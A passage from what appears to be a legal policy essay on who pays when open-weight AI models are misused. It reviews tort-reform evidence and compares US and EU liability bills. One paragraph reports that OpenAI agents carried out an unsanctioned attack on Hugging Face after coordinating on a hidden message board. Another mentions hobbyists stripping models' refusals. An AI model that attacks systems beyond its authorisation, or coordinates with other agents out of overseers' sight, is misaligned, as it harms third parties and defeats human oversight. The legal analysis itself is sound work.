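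Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, suggest that less liability could also save lives because it may lower the price of medicines, safety equipment and medical services, so people buy more of them. Carvell and colleagues found a similar fall in deaths outside hospitals, which makes better hospital treatment an unlikely explanation, but cheaper smoke alarms or handrails could still explain it. Unlike Carvell and colleagues, Rubin and Shepherd found no significant effect from limiting joint and several liability. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their own allowance for state trends and partly to Rubin and Shepherd's inclusion of overdoses, which were rising for unrelated reasons.

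They also checked whether the limits appeared to affect road deaths or overdoses, which would have suggested that something else was causing the fall. They found no significant effect on either. The result for road deaths is fairly reassuring, but the overdose estimate is so imprecise that it could hide an effect several times larger than the one they found for other accidents.

The proposed mechanism would probably fail in the haulage case. The criminal is what Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call a "disappearing defendant", someone the victim cannot bring to court. A person who uses a false name does not expect to testify, so the developer's incentive to bring them into court does not deter them. The developer may not even have that incentive in states such as Georgia and Louisiana, where juries can assign fault to unknown people. The mechanism might work on the hobbyist, who posted the altered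 copy publicly and may have an account that investigators can trace, or on a hosting company with a reputation to lose.

Carvell and colleagues found fewer deaths, but their own theory gives another reason for caution, because it predicts worse results for something like open-weight misuse. They distinguish cases in which each party's care adds to the other's from cases in which either party could prevent the harm alone, as when a careful supervisor could catch a builder's sloppy work. In the second kind of case, their model predicts too little care when the court divides the damages. Misuse resembles this kind, because the crime fails if the criminal refrains or if the developer's safeguards hold. Carvell and colleagues also expect limits on joint and several liability to cause more accidents if large organisations are best placed to prevent them.

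### When less liability did reduce care

States adopted other limits on damages in the same years, and some are closer to what several liability would do for an open-weight developer when nobody can find the misuser.

Currie and MacLeod found that caps on damages for pain and suffering raised Caesarean deliveries by about 5% and preventable complications by 6%. A cap reduces what the defendant pays without making anyone else pay more. Carvell and colleagues found no such effect of caps on accidental deaths, but they found that deaths rose by about 4.5% where states let defendants deduct what the victim's insurance had already paid. The collateral source rule traditionally forbids this deduction. The effect disappeared after the change had been in place for more than four or five years.

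These results support the basic prediction about safeguard spending, but reviews of the medical evidence support it less. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* and found that most showed no link between liability risk and the quality of care. Doctors' insurance may explain some of this, and an open-weight developer without insurance would have more to lose.

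The standard of care may matter more than the amount of damages. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, studied hospital records in states that changed their definition of medical negligence. Treatment seemed to improve when the law began to expect higher clinical standards, but they found no evidence that it got worse after states capped damages. A developer might likewise respond more to a clear duty to test a worsened copy of its model than to a larger share of an uncertain award. This fits the prediction that, under negligence, developers adopt whatever safeguards the court requires.

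Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on changes to malpractice law. They conclude that limits on joint and several liability appear to improve the quality of some care outside obstetrics and diagnostic testing. But they warn that older studies rarely deal with a statistical problem that researchers have only recently understood. When states change their laws in different years, the usual method partly uses the early states as a comparison for the later ones. This can distort the result if the effect varies between states or grows over time, as it did in the study of accidental deaths. The method would probably understate a steadily growing benefit, but differences between states could cause an error in either direction. It would be safer to recalculate the 13% and 3% figures with newer methods before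 relying on them.

### Stings and lawsuits against gun dealers

The liability prediction has held up better where a supplier could still refuse a customer. In 1998, undercover police bought guns from shops in Chicago's suburbs while making it obvious that the purchases were illegal. The city then sued dealers, distributors and gunmakers. Detroit and Gary, Indiana, took similar action the following year.

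Daniel Webster and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University examined the results in 2006. They counted guns that police had recovered within a year of their first sale in a shop, because a short gap often indicates trafficking, and compared the three cities with others. Recoveries of these guns fell abruptly by 46% in Chicago (95% confidence interval about 31% to 59%), fell more gradually in Detroit, and did not change significantly in Gary. Chicago dealers seem to have changed their behaviour even though the city's suit later failed in the Illinois Supreme Court and it never collected damages.

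New York City ran similar stings on dealers in other states and sued 27 of them in 2006. Most settled and accepted outside monitoring of their sales. Webster and Jon Vernick found that guns sold by the dealers they studied were more than 80% less likely to turn up in New York crimes afterwards.

In both episodes, the lawsuits coincided with undercover operations and heavy publicity, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of civil liability. Recovered guns are also an indirect measure of harm, since a criminal who cannot get a new gun may use an old one. Another of Webster's studies suggests that publicity alone can have a large effect. One shop near Milwaukee had sold more than half of the new guns that police there recovered from criminals. In 1999, after studies had publicised data on such shops, it stopped selling small, cheap handguns, and recoveries of new guns in the city fell by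 44%. After Congress restricted the release of gun-tracing data in 2003, the number of guns going quickly from that shop to criminals roughly tripled.

The dealer studies support putting duties on companies that can screen their customers and make sales that investigators can trace. Companies that run models or rent out computing power fit that description, but developers of open-weight models mostly do not.

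### The 2018 amendment to Section 230

In 2018, Congress passed a law that let sex trafficking victims and state prosecutors pursue some websites that Section 230 had protected. It applied to sites that knowingly assisted trafficking, and also created a federal crime of running a site with intent to promote prostitution. Within two days of the Senate vote in March, before the president had signed the law, the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its entire American personals section, including ordinary dating advertisements. It said it could not take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". Reddit banned several forums related to sex work in the same week.

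The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new crime in only one case. It also found that the market had moved to sites abroad and spread across more sites, which made it harder for the police to gather evidence.

In a study published in 2020, Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed sex workers about the effects of FOSTA, the 2018 amendment to Section 230. Of the 98 people who answered online, about 72% said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The survey had no comparison group, and respondents chose to take part. It also could not separate FOSTA's effects from those of the FBI's seizure of Backpage, the leading site for sex work advertisements, which took place under older laws five days before the president signed FOSTA. Apple's removal of Tumblr's app from its store over images of child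 abuse, shortly before Tumblr banned adult content in December 2018, explains that ban at least as well as FOSTA, which is sometimes blamed for it.

Craigslist's decision is the clearest evidence because it came before the Backpage seizure and the company gave its reason. It supports Hua and Spier's concern that liable platforms may block too much. Craigslist removed the lawful advertisements even though Congress had limited the trafficking provision to knowing assistance.

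A website that distributes model files could react in the same way. It earns very little from any one file, so if it became liable for some altered models, it might delete every model without refusals, including those that security researchers use. People who wanted the files could then get them from a foreign site. We can infer less from the amendment about developers, because they cannot recall what they have published.

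### How closely the evidence fits

| Prediction | Evidence | Closeness to open weights |
|---|---|---|
| A party that expects to pay less will take less care | Mixed. Currie and MacLeod found more complications after damage caps, but Mello and colleagues found that most malpractice studies show no link | Moderate: developers also choose how much care to take, but doctors have insurance and professional reputations |
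| Joint and several liability leads to more care than several liability when the wrongdoer cannot pay | No direct test. Complications and accidental deaths fell after states limited joint liability, according to Currie and MacLeod and Carvell and colleagues | Low: doctors, landlords and contractors are usually identifiable, while many misusers are not |
| Developers meet the standard that courts set | Limited support. Frakes and Jena found signs of better treatment after states raised the standard of care | Moderate: medicine has clearer standards than AI safety testing |
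| A supplier with little to gain withdraws when its legal risk rises | Strong support from the implant suppliers in Galasso and Luo | Fairly high for universities and volunteers, lower for companies that profit from release or can host instead |
| A statutory shield brings suppliers back | Weak support. Implant patenting recovered four to five years after the 1998 Act | Low to moderate: patients could still sue implant makers |
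| Liability works better on suppliers that can refuse customers | Fairly strong support from the gun-dealer studies, although stings and publicity came with the lawsuits | High for companies that run models, low for developers after publication |
| Liable intermediaries remove lawful material too | Craigslist closed its personals section in 2018, but there is no good estimate of the overall effect | High for sites that distribute weights, lower for developers |

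## Reading a law or bill for who pays

Legislatures can override most of the case law on misuse, and several are considering it. Who would pay under a new law often depends on a definition near the front or a qualifying phrase near the back, and press releases rarely mention either. Six questions help a reader find the clauses that matter:

1. Who counts as the developer after somebody modifies the model?
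2. What standard applies: negligence, strict liability or something weaker?
3. How does the text divide the damages, and who bears a share that nobody can collect?
4. Can the developer use a third party's crime as a defence?
5. Does the text treat open weights differently?
6. Can a contract shift the loss to someone else?

The table lists the answers for four texts. SB 1047 was a California bill on catastrophic risks, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would create federal product liability claims against AI developers. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill usually called SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for some disasters. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and covers software as well as physical goods.

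| Question | SB 1047 | AI LEAD Act | SB 3444 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer after modification | The original developer, unless the modifier spent over $10 million on very large-scale retraining | The original developer, plus anyone who makes a "substantial modification" | Whoever trained the frontier model | The original manufacturer, plus a business that substantially modifies the product |
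| Standard | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Negligence, broken warranty, or strict liability for a dangerous defect | No liability for certain disasters without intent or recklessness, if the developer meets conditions | Strict liability for a defect |
| Division of damages | No general rule | Joint and several, but for each party's own "portion" | Existing law | Joint and several among liable businesses |
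| Third party's crime | No defence if the model "materially enabled" the harm | No automatic defence if the misuse was foreseeable, but the victim must prove proximate cause | The shield covers some attacks by third parties | Does not reduce liability for a defect |
| Open weights | Same duty of care, but shutdown only for copies the developer controls | No exemption | No special rule | Exempt if the software is free, open-source and non-commercial |
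| Contracts | Cannot shift liability to customers | Cannot waive rights or unreasonably limit liability | No rule | Cannot limit the victim's rights |

### Which victims can sue

These answers help only victims whom the text covers. Under the EU directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, mainly for injury and for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for business, so neither the haulage firm nor the factory could claim. A patient injured when a criminal shut down a hospital's computers might be able to.

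The AI LEAD Act would get the haulage firm past the economic-loss rule, because it counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, but it may not let the firm sue. Its definition of a claimant includes companies, yet the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A judge might let the firm sue anyway, since the heading of the section on developers refers to harm to a "business or consumer". A drafter who wants companies to recover can add them to the list.

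### SB 1047 and the law that followed it

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. California's attorney general, not the victims, would have enforced that duty.

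The duty also covered modified copies. Responsibility passed to a modifier only if the retraining cost more than $10 million and used a very large amount of computing power. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly every altered copy.

This was the main complaint from supporters of open-source AI. Shortly before the California Assembly voted in August 2024, Reason magazine argued that the bill would hold developers liable for other people's harmful modifications and misuse. It also said the bill gave no concrete guidance on which guardrails would protect a developer, so companies would keep their models closed.

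The first objection is exaggerated. By the time of the vote, the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and covered only catastrophes. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. The bill also excluded harm from information that was reasonably available elsewhere, which gave developers a limited version of the marginal-risk defence. The complaint about guidance is stronger. Researchers still had no agreed standard for testing worsened copies in 2026, so a developer could hardly have known in 2024 how much testing a court would expect.

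Other critics thought the bill too weak. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI objected that a laboratory would face consequences only if the attorney general could prove that its safety plan fell short. It argued for strict liability, so that laboratories would focus on making their systems safe instead of completing a checklist. It answered the worry about innovation by saying that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, but this answer is weaker for a developer that gives its weights away.

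Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it regulated only the largest models, and he thought this might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It is a transparency law and created no new liability for harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators traded away liability provisions and that the technology industry had lobbied to weaken the bill. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model under their control, whereas the version of SB 53 it analysed required them only to disclose whether they could.

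New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such laws can help a victim indirectly, because a developer that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it gives a plaintiff good evidence of carelessness.

### When a modification changes who is liable

Under the AI LEAD Act, a person who makes a "substantial modification" to a model is liable as a developer. The change must be deliberate, and it must alter the model's purpose, function, design or intended use in a way that was "not authorized or reasonably anticipated" by the original developer.

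Developers can easily foresee that people will strip out a model's refusals, as the hobbyist did in the haulage case. The hobbyist's change is therefore probably not a substantial modification, and the hobbyist may escape liability because the practice is so common. The victim's best reply is that the hobbyist "produced" a new model, which would also make the hobbyist a developer under the bill.

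The original developer could instead argue that a change qualifies if it is either unauthorised or unanticipated. A licence that forbade removing the safeguards would then be enough to make their removal qualify. In ordinary English the phrase means that the change must be neither authorised nor anticipated, but a great deal of money depends on the reading, and using "neither … nor" in the text would remove the ambiguity.

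Even if the hobbyist's change qualifies, it gives the original developer a defence only against strict liability, not negligence, and only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm. A victim can reply that the hobbyist removed the refusals but the original developer supplied the hacking ability.

Negligence would be harder to prove than the bill's broad definition of "design" suggests. The definition includes the choice of training data and the testing of the model, so it seems to cover a failure to test for hacking. But the victim must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and no known safeguard reliably survives retraining the model for hacking. Keeping the model on the developer's own servers would have reduced the risk, though a judge might regard that as a different way to distribute the same design. The bill waives the requirement to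 prove an alternative design if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but it does not expressly define that term, as the law firm Leake Andersson notes in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

Two versions of the same rule can lead to opposite conclusions about who is liable. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published model bills for state legislatures, including one on product liability. The one-page summary of that bill keeps the developer liable unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model, but the full bill's statement of purposes mentions only substantial alteration. Removing a model's refusals is a substantial but foreseeable change, so the developer would remain liable under the summary's wording but might escape liability under the statement of purposes. A legislature that borrows the bill should make the wording consistent.

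The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for open weights and no requirement that a release be commercial, so a university or a volunteer could be liable for a free model. Victims could sue within four years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would also cover suits filed after enactment over harm that occurred before it. That matters more for open weights than for most products, because a developer cannot withdraw a model it published before it knew what the law would be.

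### Joint and several liability with a qualification

The AI LEAD Act would allow a court to make a developer and a deployer "jointly and severally liable" for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the model, including a criminal. The two quoted phrases conflict. In the factory case, where the jury puts 20% of the fault on the developer, the first suggests that the developer pays $9.9 million and the second suggests $2 million.

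A plaintiff has a good argument for the higher figure. The clause concerns the harm that each party's conduct caused, not each party's percentage of fault. If the break-in would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, the developer and the criminal each caused all $10 million of the damage. "Portion" would then matter only when the parties had done separate damage. The developer will reply that "portion" is pointless if it can mean the whole. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence on who bears a share that the victim cannot collect.

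The bill's rule for parties who cannot pay covers developers, but not criminals who have disappeared. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. This would help people harmed by a foreign model that an American company runs for its customers. It does not help the haulage firm, because the criminal has disappeared and the company that rented out the server probably did not "operate" the model.

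Foreign developers would also have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. This would make it easier for an American victim to start a case, but not necessarily to collect damages.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, appears to favour victims more clearly. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), joint and several liability would apply where both the developer and the deployer had contributed to the harm. A deployer who substantially modified a model or intentionally misused it would be liable as a developer. But these provisions closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act, so it is worth checking whether the draft contains the same reference to a "portion" before relying on it. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years, which would remove the best defence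 of a website that distributes altered models.

Colorado's 2026 AI legislation instead divides responsibility by relative fault. A general Colorado tort statute from 1986 usually limits each defendant to its own percentage and lets defendants assign fault to people who are not in court. If the factory's claim fell under that statute, the developer would pay $2 million. California also compares fault, but it keeps joint liability for economic loss, so a developer there can still owe the criminal's share of that loss. The new Colorado rule is meant for automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, where the business that used the system is usually easy to find.

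### Unintended acts and deliberate crimes

The AI LEAD Act's most useful phrase for a victim of misuse is in its strict liability clause, which covers a defective model that is unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". A developer could not defeat a claim under this clause merely by showing that the user had broken the law. But the victim would still have to prove that the defect was a proximate cause of the harm, so the developer could argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause.

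Proposals from the autumn of 2026 mostly respond to agents that act without orders. The July attack on Hugging Face is the usual example. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation by the testing organisation METR, which found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. More than 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

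In October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Of these proposals, it most closely fits the haulage firm's loss. Its effect on open weights depends on what a developer must have known or done wrong to be liable. If liability requires knowledge of the particular attack, a developer that only published weights would almost never be liable. If a developer is liable simply because its model did the hacking, the bill would impose something close to strict liability.

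*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. Who pays under the bill therefore depends partly on when an agent belongs to the developer. OpenAI's test agents plainly belonged to OpenAI, but a criminal who downloads a model, connects it to hacking software and runs it on a rented server has arguably built his own agent.

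The SAFE AI Act raises the same problem. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, promising civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Civil penalties go to the government and do not compensate victims. The draft text followed on 2 December (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes an "ambitious liability regime" under which developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

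Critics say that this would make developers liable for copies that other people have fine-tuned. Whether they are right depends partly on whose intention counts. If the test is the developer's intention, nearly all misuse is unintended, since a developer does not intend a stranger to rob a haulage firm, and the critics are right to worry. But an unintended action by a model naturally means one that nobody asked it to take. The criminal in the haulage case asked for what the model did, so on that reading the developer would not be liable to the firm, whether or not the copy had been fine-tuned.

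The critics have a better case when a fine-tuned copy does something its user didn't intend. Suppose an honest business downloads the hobbyist's version to test its own network, and the model attacks a neighbouring company instead. That action is unintended on either reading, so liability depends on whether an altered copy still counts as the developer's model. Cases that mix intended and unintended harm are even harder, such as when a criminal directs an agent at one firm and it spreads to twenty others.

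A drafter who wants other laws to cover deliberate misuse could refer to actions "not intended by the person operating the model". They would also need a separate clause on altered copies of the model, because the word "unintended" does not exclude them.

### Shields for developers

Some proposals would protect developers instead. The narrowest is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It covers AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. The professional would remain liable to the client, and the bill would protect the developer in return for disclosure.

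To qualify for the shield, according to VentureBeat, the developer must publish the model's standing instructions and information about its training data, evaluation methods, intended uses and known failures. It must update this documentation within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw. It loses the shield if it misses that deadline or acts recklessly.

The case for the RISE Act is that a doctor can check an AI's advice, has insurance and already owes the patient a duty of care. Better documentation helps the doctor check the advice, though De Chiara and colleagues' model suggests that the bill's liability shield for developers would stop making sense once the technology no longer needed checking. These reasons would not justify shielding a developer from lawsuits by crime victims, who have no insured professional to sue, and the bill does not extend the shield to non-professional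 use.

SB 3444 covers much larger losses. It defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. A developer that had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on the model would not be liable for a critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

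The definition produces some odd results. If a runaway agent did $900 million of damage, the developer would face ordinary tort law, but at $1 billion it could use the shield. The developer could also use the shield if a terrorist made a biological weapon with published weights, but not if a thief personally directed a billion-dollar hacking campaign, because a human controlled the hacking. The losses of the haulage firm and the factory are far below the threshold, so the bill would not affect their claims.

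The conditions are also undemanding. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of matters such as the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, and the bill sets no minimum for any of them, so a developer could write a weak protocol and follow it faithfully. The duty to describe monitoring applies only to models the developer itself deploys, so a developer that only publishes weights has less to describe. Neither document is required if the developer foresees no material difference in capability or risk from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer could keep the shield through a series of small steps while the total risk rose considerably.

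The best argument for SB 3444 is that tort law would not compensate most victims of such a disaster anyway. In the earlier example, a developer worth $2 billion could pay only a fifth of a $10 billion loss. Under the shield, the public gives up that fifth in return for published safety information, and a developer that behaved reasonably no longer faces the threat of bankruptcy. But the public might get the information without giving up compensation, as transparency laws like SB 53 show. The shield also removes much of the remaining incentive to spend on safeguards against the worst outcomes, since it protects a developer that meets its conditions even if the developer was careless.

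The other model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) takes the opposite approach to the same kinds of disaster. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and give victims six years from discovery to sue. The bill declares the release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, so plaintiffs would not have to argue this themselves, an argument courts have usually rejected in cases against sellers and distributors. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously.

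Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has proposed a safe harbour in which private organisations would certify developers that met their safety standards. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over what users did with their models. A draft statute by Ball also treats whoever fine-tunes a model as the developer of the fine-tuned version. If both rules were in force, the haulage firm could sue the hobbyist, who probably has no money, but could not sue a certified developer for the criminal's misuse.

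Certification could encourage open release. The fear that a court will wrongly call it careless can be enough to make a careful developer host a model instead of publishing the weights, and a certificate could remove that fear. Certifiers could also update their tests faster than courts can decide cases, and could insist on testing a worsened copy of the model.

However, the safe harbour takes away the claim that victims of misuse are most likely to need. Certifiers would also depend on developers for business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A certified developer would save nothing in damages by doing more than the certificate required. A legislature could reduce these problems by treating certification as a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut. It could also protect certified developers only from the criminal's share of the damages. The developer in the factory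 case would then owe $2 million if it had been careless, instead of $9.9 million or nothing.

### Contracts that move the loss

A developer's contract cannot bind the victim, but it can make a customer repay the developer for damages paid to the victim. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model might agree to this because it has no bargaining power, and could then go bankrupt over a flaw it did not create.

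SB 1047 would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to customers in return for access to its products. It would also have let a court hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. A drafter worried about companies publishing through an almost empty subsidiary could reuse that clause.

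The AI LEAD Act is less precise. It bars terms that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability, but strictly speaking, a promise to repay the developer does neither. The victim keeps every right, and the promise changes only who finally pays. The Future of Life Institute's model bills expressly void such promises. A drafter who follows them should exempt ordinary insurance, which is also a contract under which someone else bears the developer's loss.

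For open weights, these clauses matter mostly to businesses that adapt or host a model, since a criminal would not repay the developer anyway.

### The European directives

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that first reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier releases remain under the 1985 directive it replaces. Two similar open-weight models, both still in wide use, could therefore fall under different rules because one was released a month earlier.

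Under the directive, if two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any of them. The directive also forbids courts to reduce a business's liability because a third party's act contributed to the damage. These rules appear to give a victim of misuse everything that Section 14 of the American Restatement offers, while the developer keeps any right under national law to recover the money from the criminal.

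But this rule helps only a victim who has already proved a defect. The directive's preamble gives the example of somebody exploiting a cybersecurity weakness in a product. If a thief opens a badly designed smart lock, the lock has failed the person who relied on it, and its maker cannot escape liability by blaming the thief. A model that helps a criminal attack an outsider, however, has worked as the criminal wanted, so the victim would have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect a model to resist such use. A product's reasonably foreseeable use is relevant to that question, but under the preamble this includes misuse only when it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, a description that fits deliberate crime poorly.

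Under the directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. A developer that lists the removal of refusals in its risk assessment will therefore find it harder to pass responsibility to the modifier, though leaving out such an obvious risk would probably not look better in court.

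Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its supplier provides it outside commercial activity. That probably protects a volunteer, often a university, and probably the hobbyist too, so the victim might have nobody in the chain to sue under the directive. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services is less clearly protected, because no court has yet decided how closely a free release must be tied to a business before it counts as commercial. The exemption also covers only software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute, and many open-weight licences do not allow all of that.

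A company that uses exempt software in a commercial product can still be liable for defects in that software. A hospital patient hurt by a faulty diagnostic tool could therefore sue the toolmaker even if the model inside came from volunteers. This rule works well for accidents, but when a criminal runs the weights directly, the victim has no toolmaker to sue.

Victims whom the directive leaves out must rely on each country's own negligence law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. The Future of Life Institute supported the aim of adapting civil liability to AI, arguing that it would encourage developers to reduce risks before release. The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's proven fault had led to the AI's harmful output. It would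 not have created strict liability or decided how to divide damages.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. In October 2026, the European Parliament was split over whether to revive it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist MEP, argued to Jahangir for a renewed European approach. Opponents of the original proposal had argued that lawmakers should first see how the new product rules worked.

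Waiting would produce little evidence about cases like the haulage firm's, because companies cannot claim under those rules. But reviving the old text unchanged would not help the firm much. Its disclosure rule covered systems that EU law classes as high-risk because of their intended use, such as screening job applicants, and a general model that a criminal turned into a hacking tool may never fall into that class. Even with the old text's presumption about causation, the firm would still have had to prove that the developer was careless and that the criminal used that developer's model.
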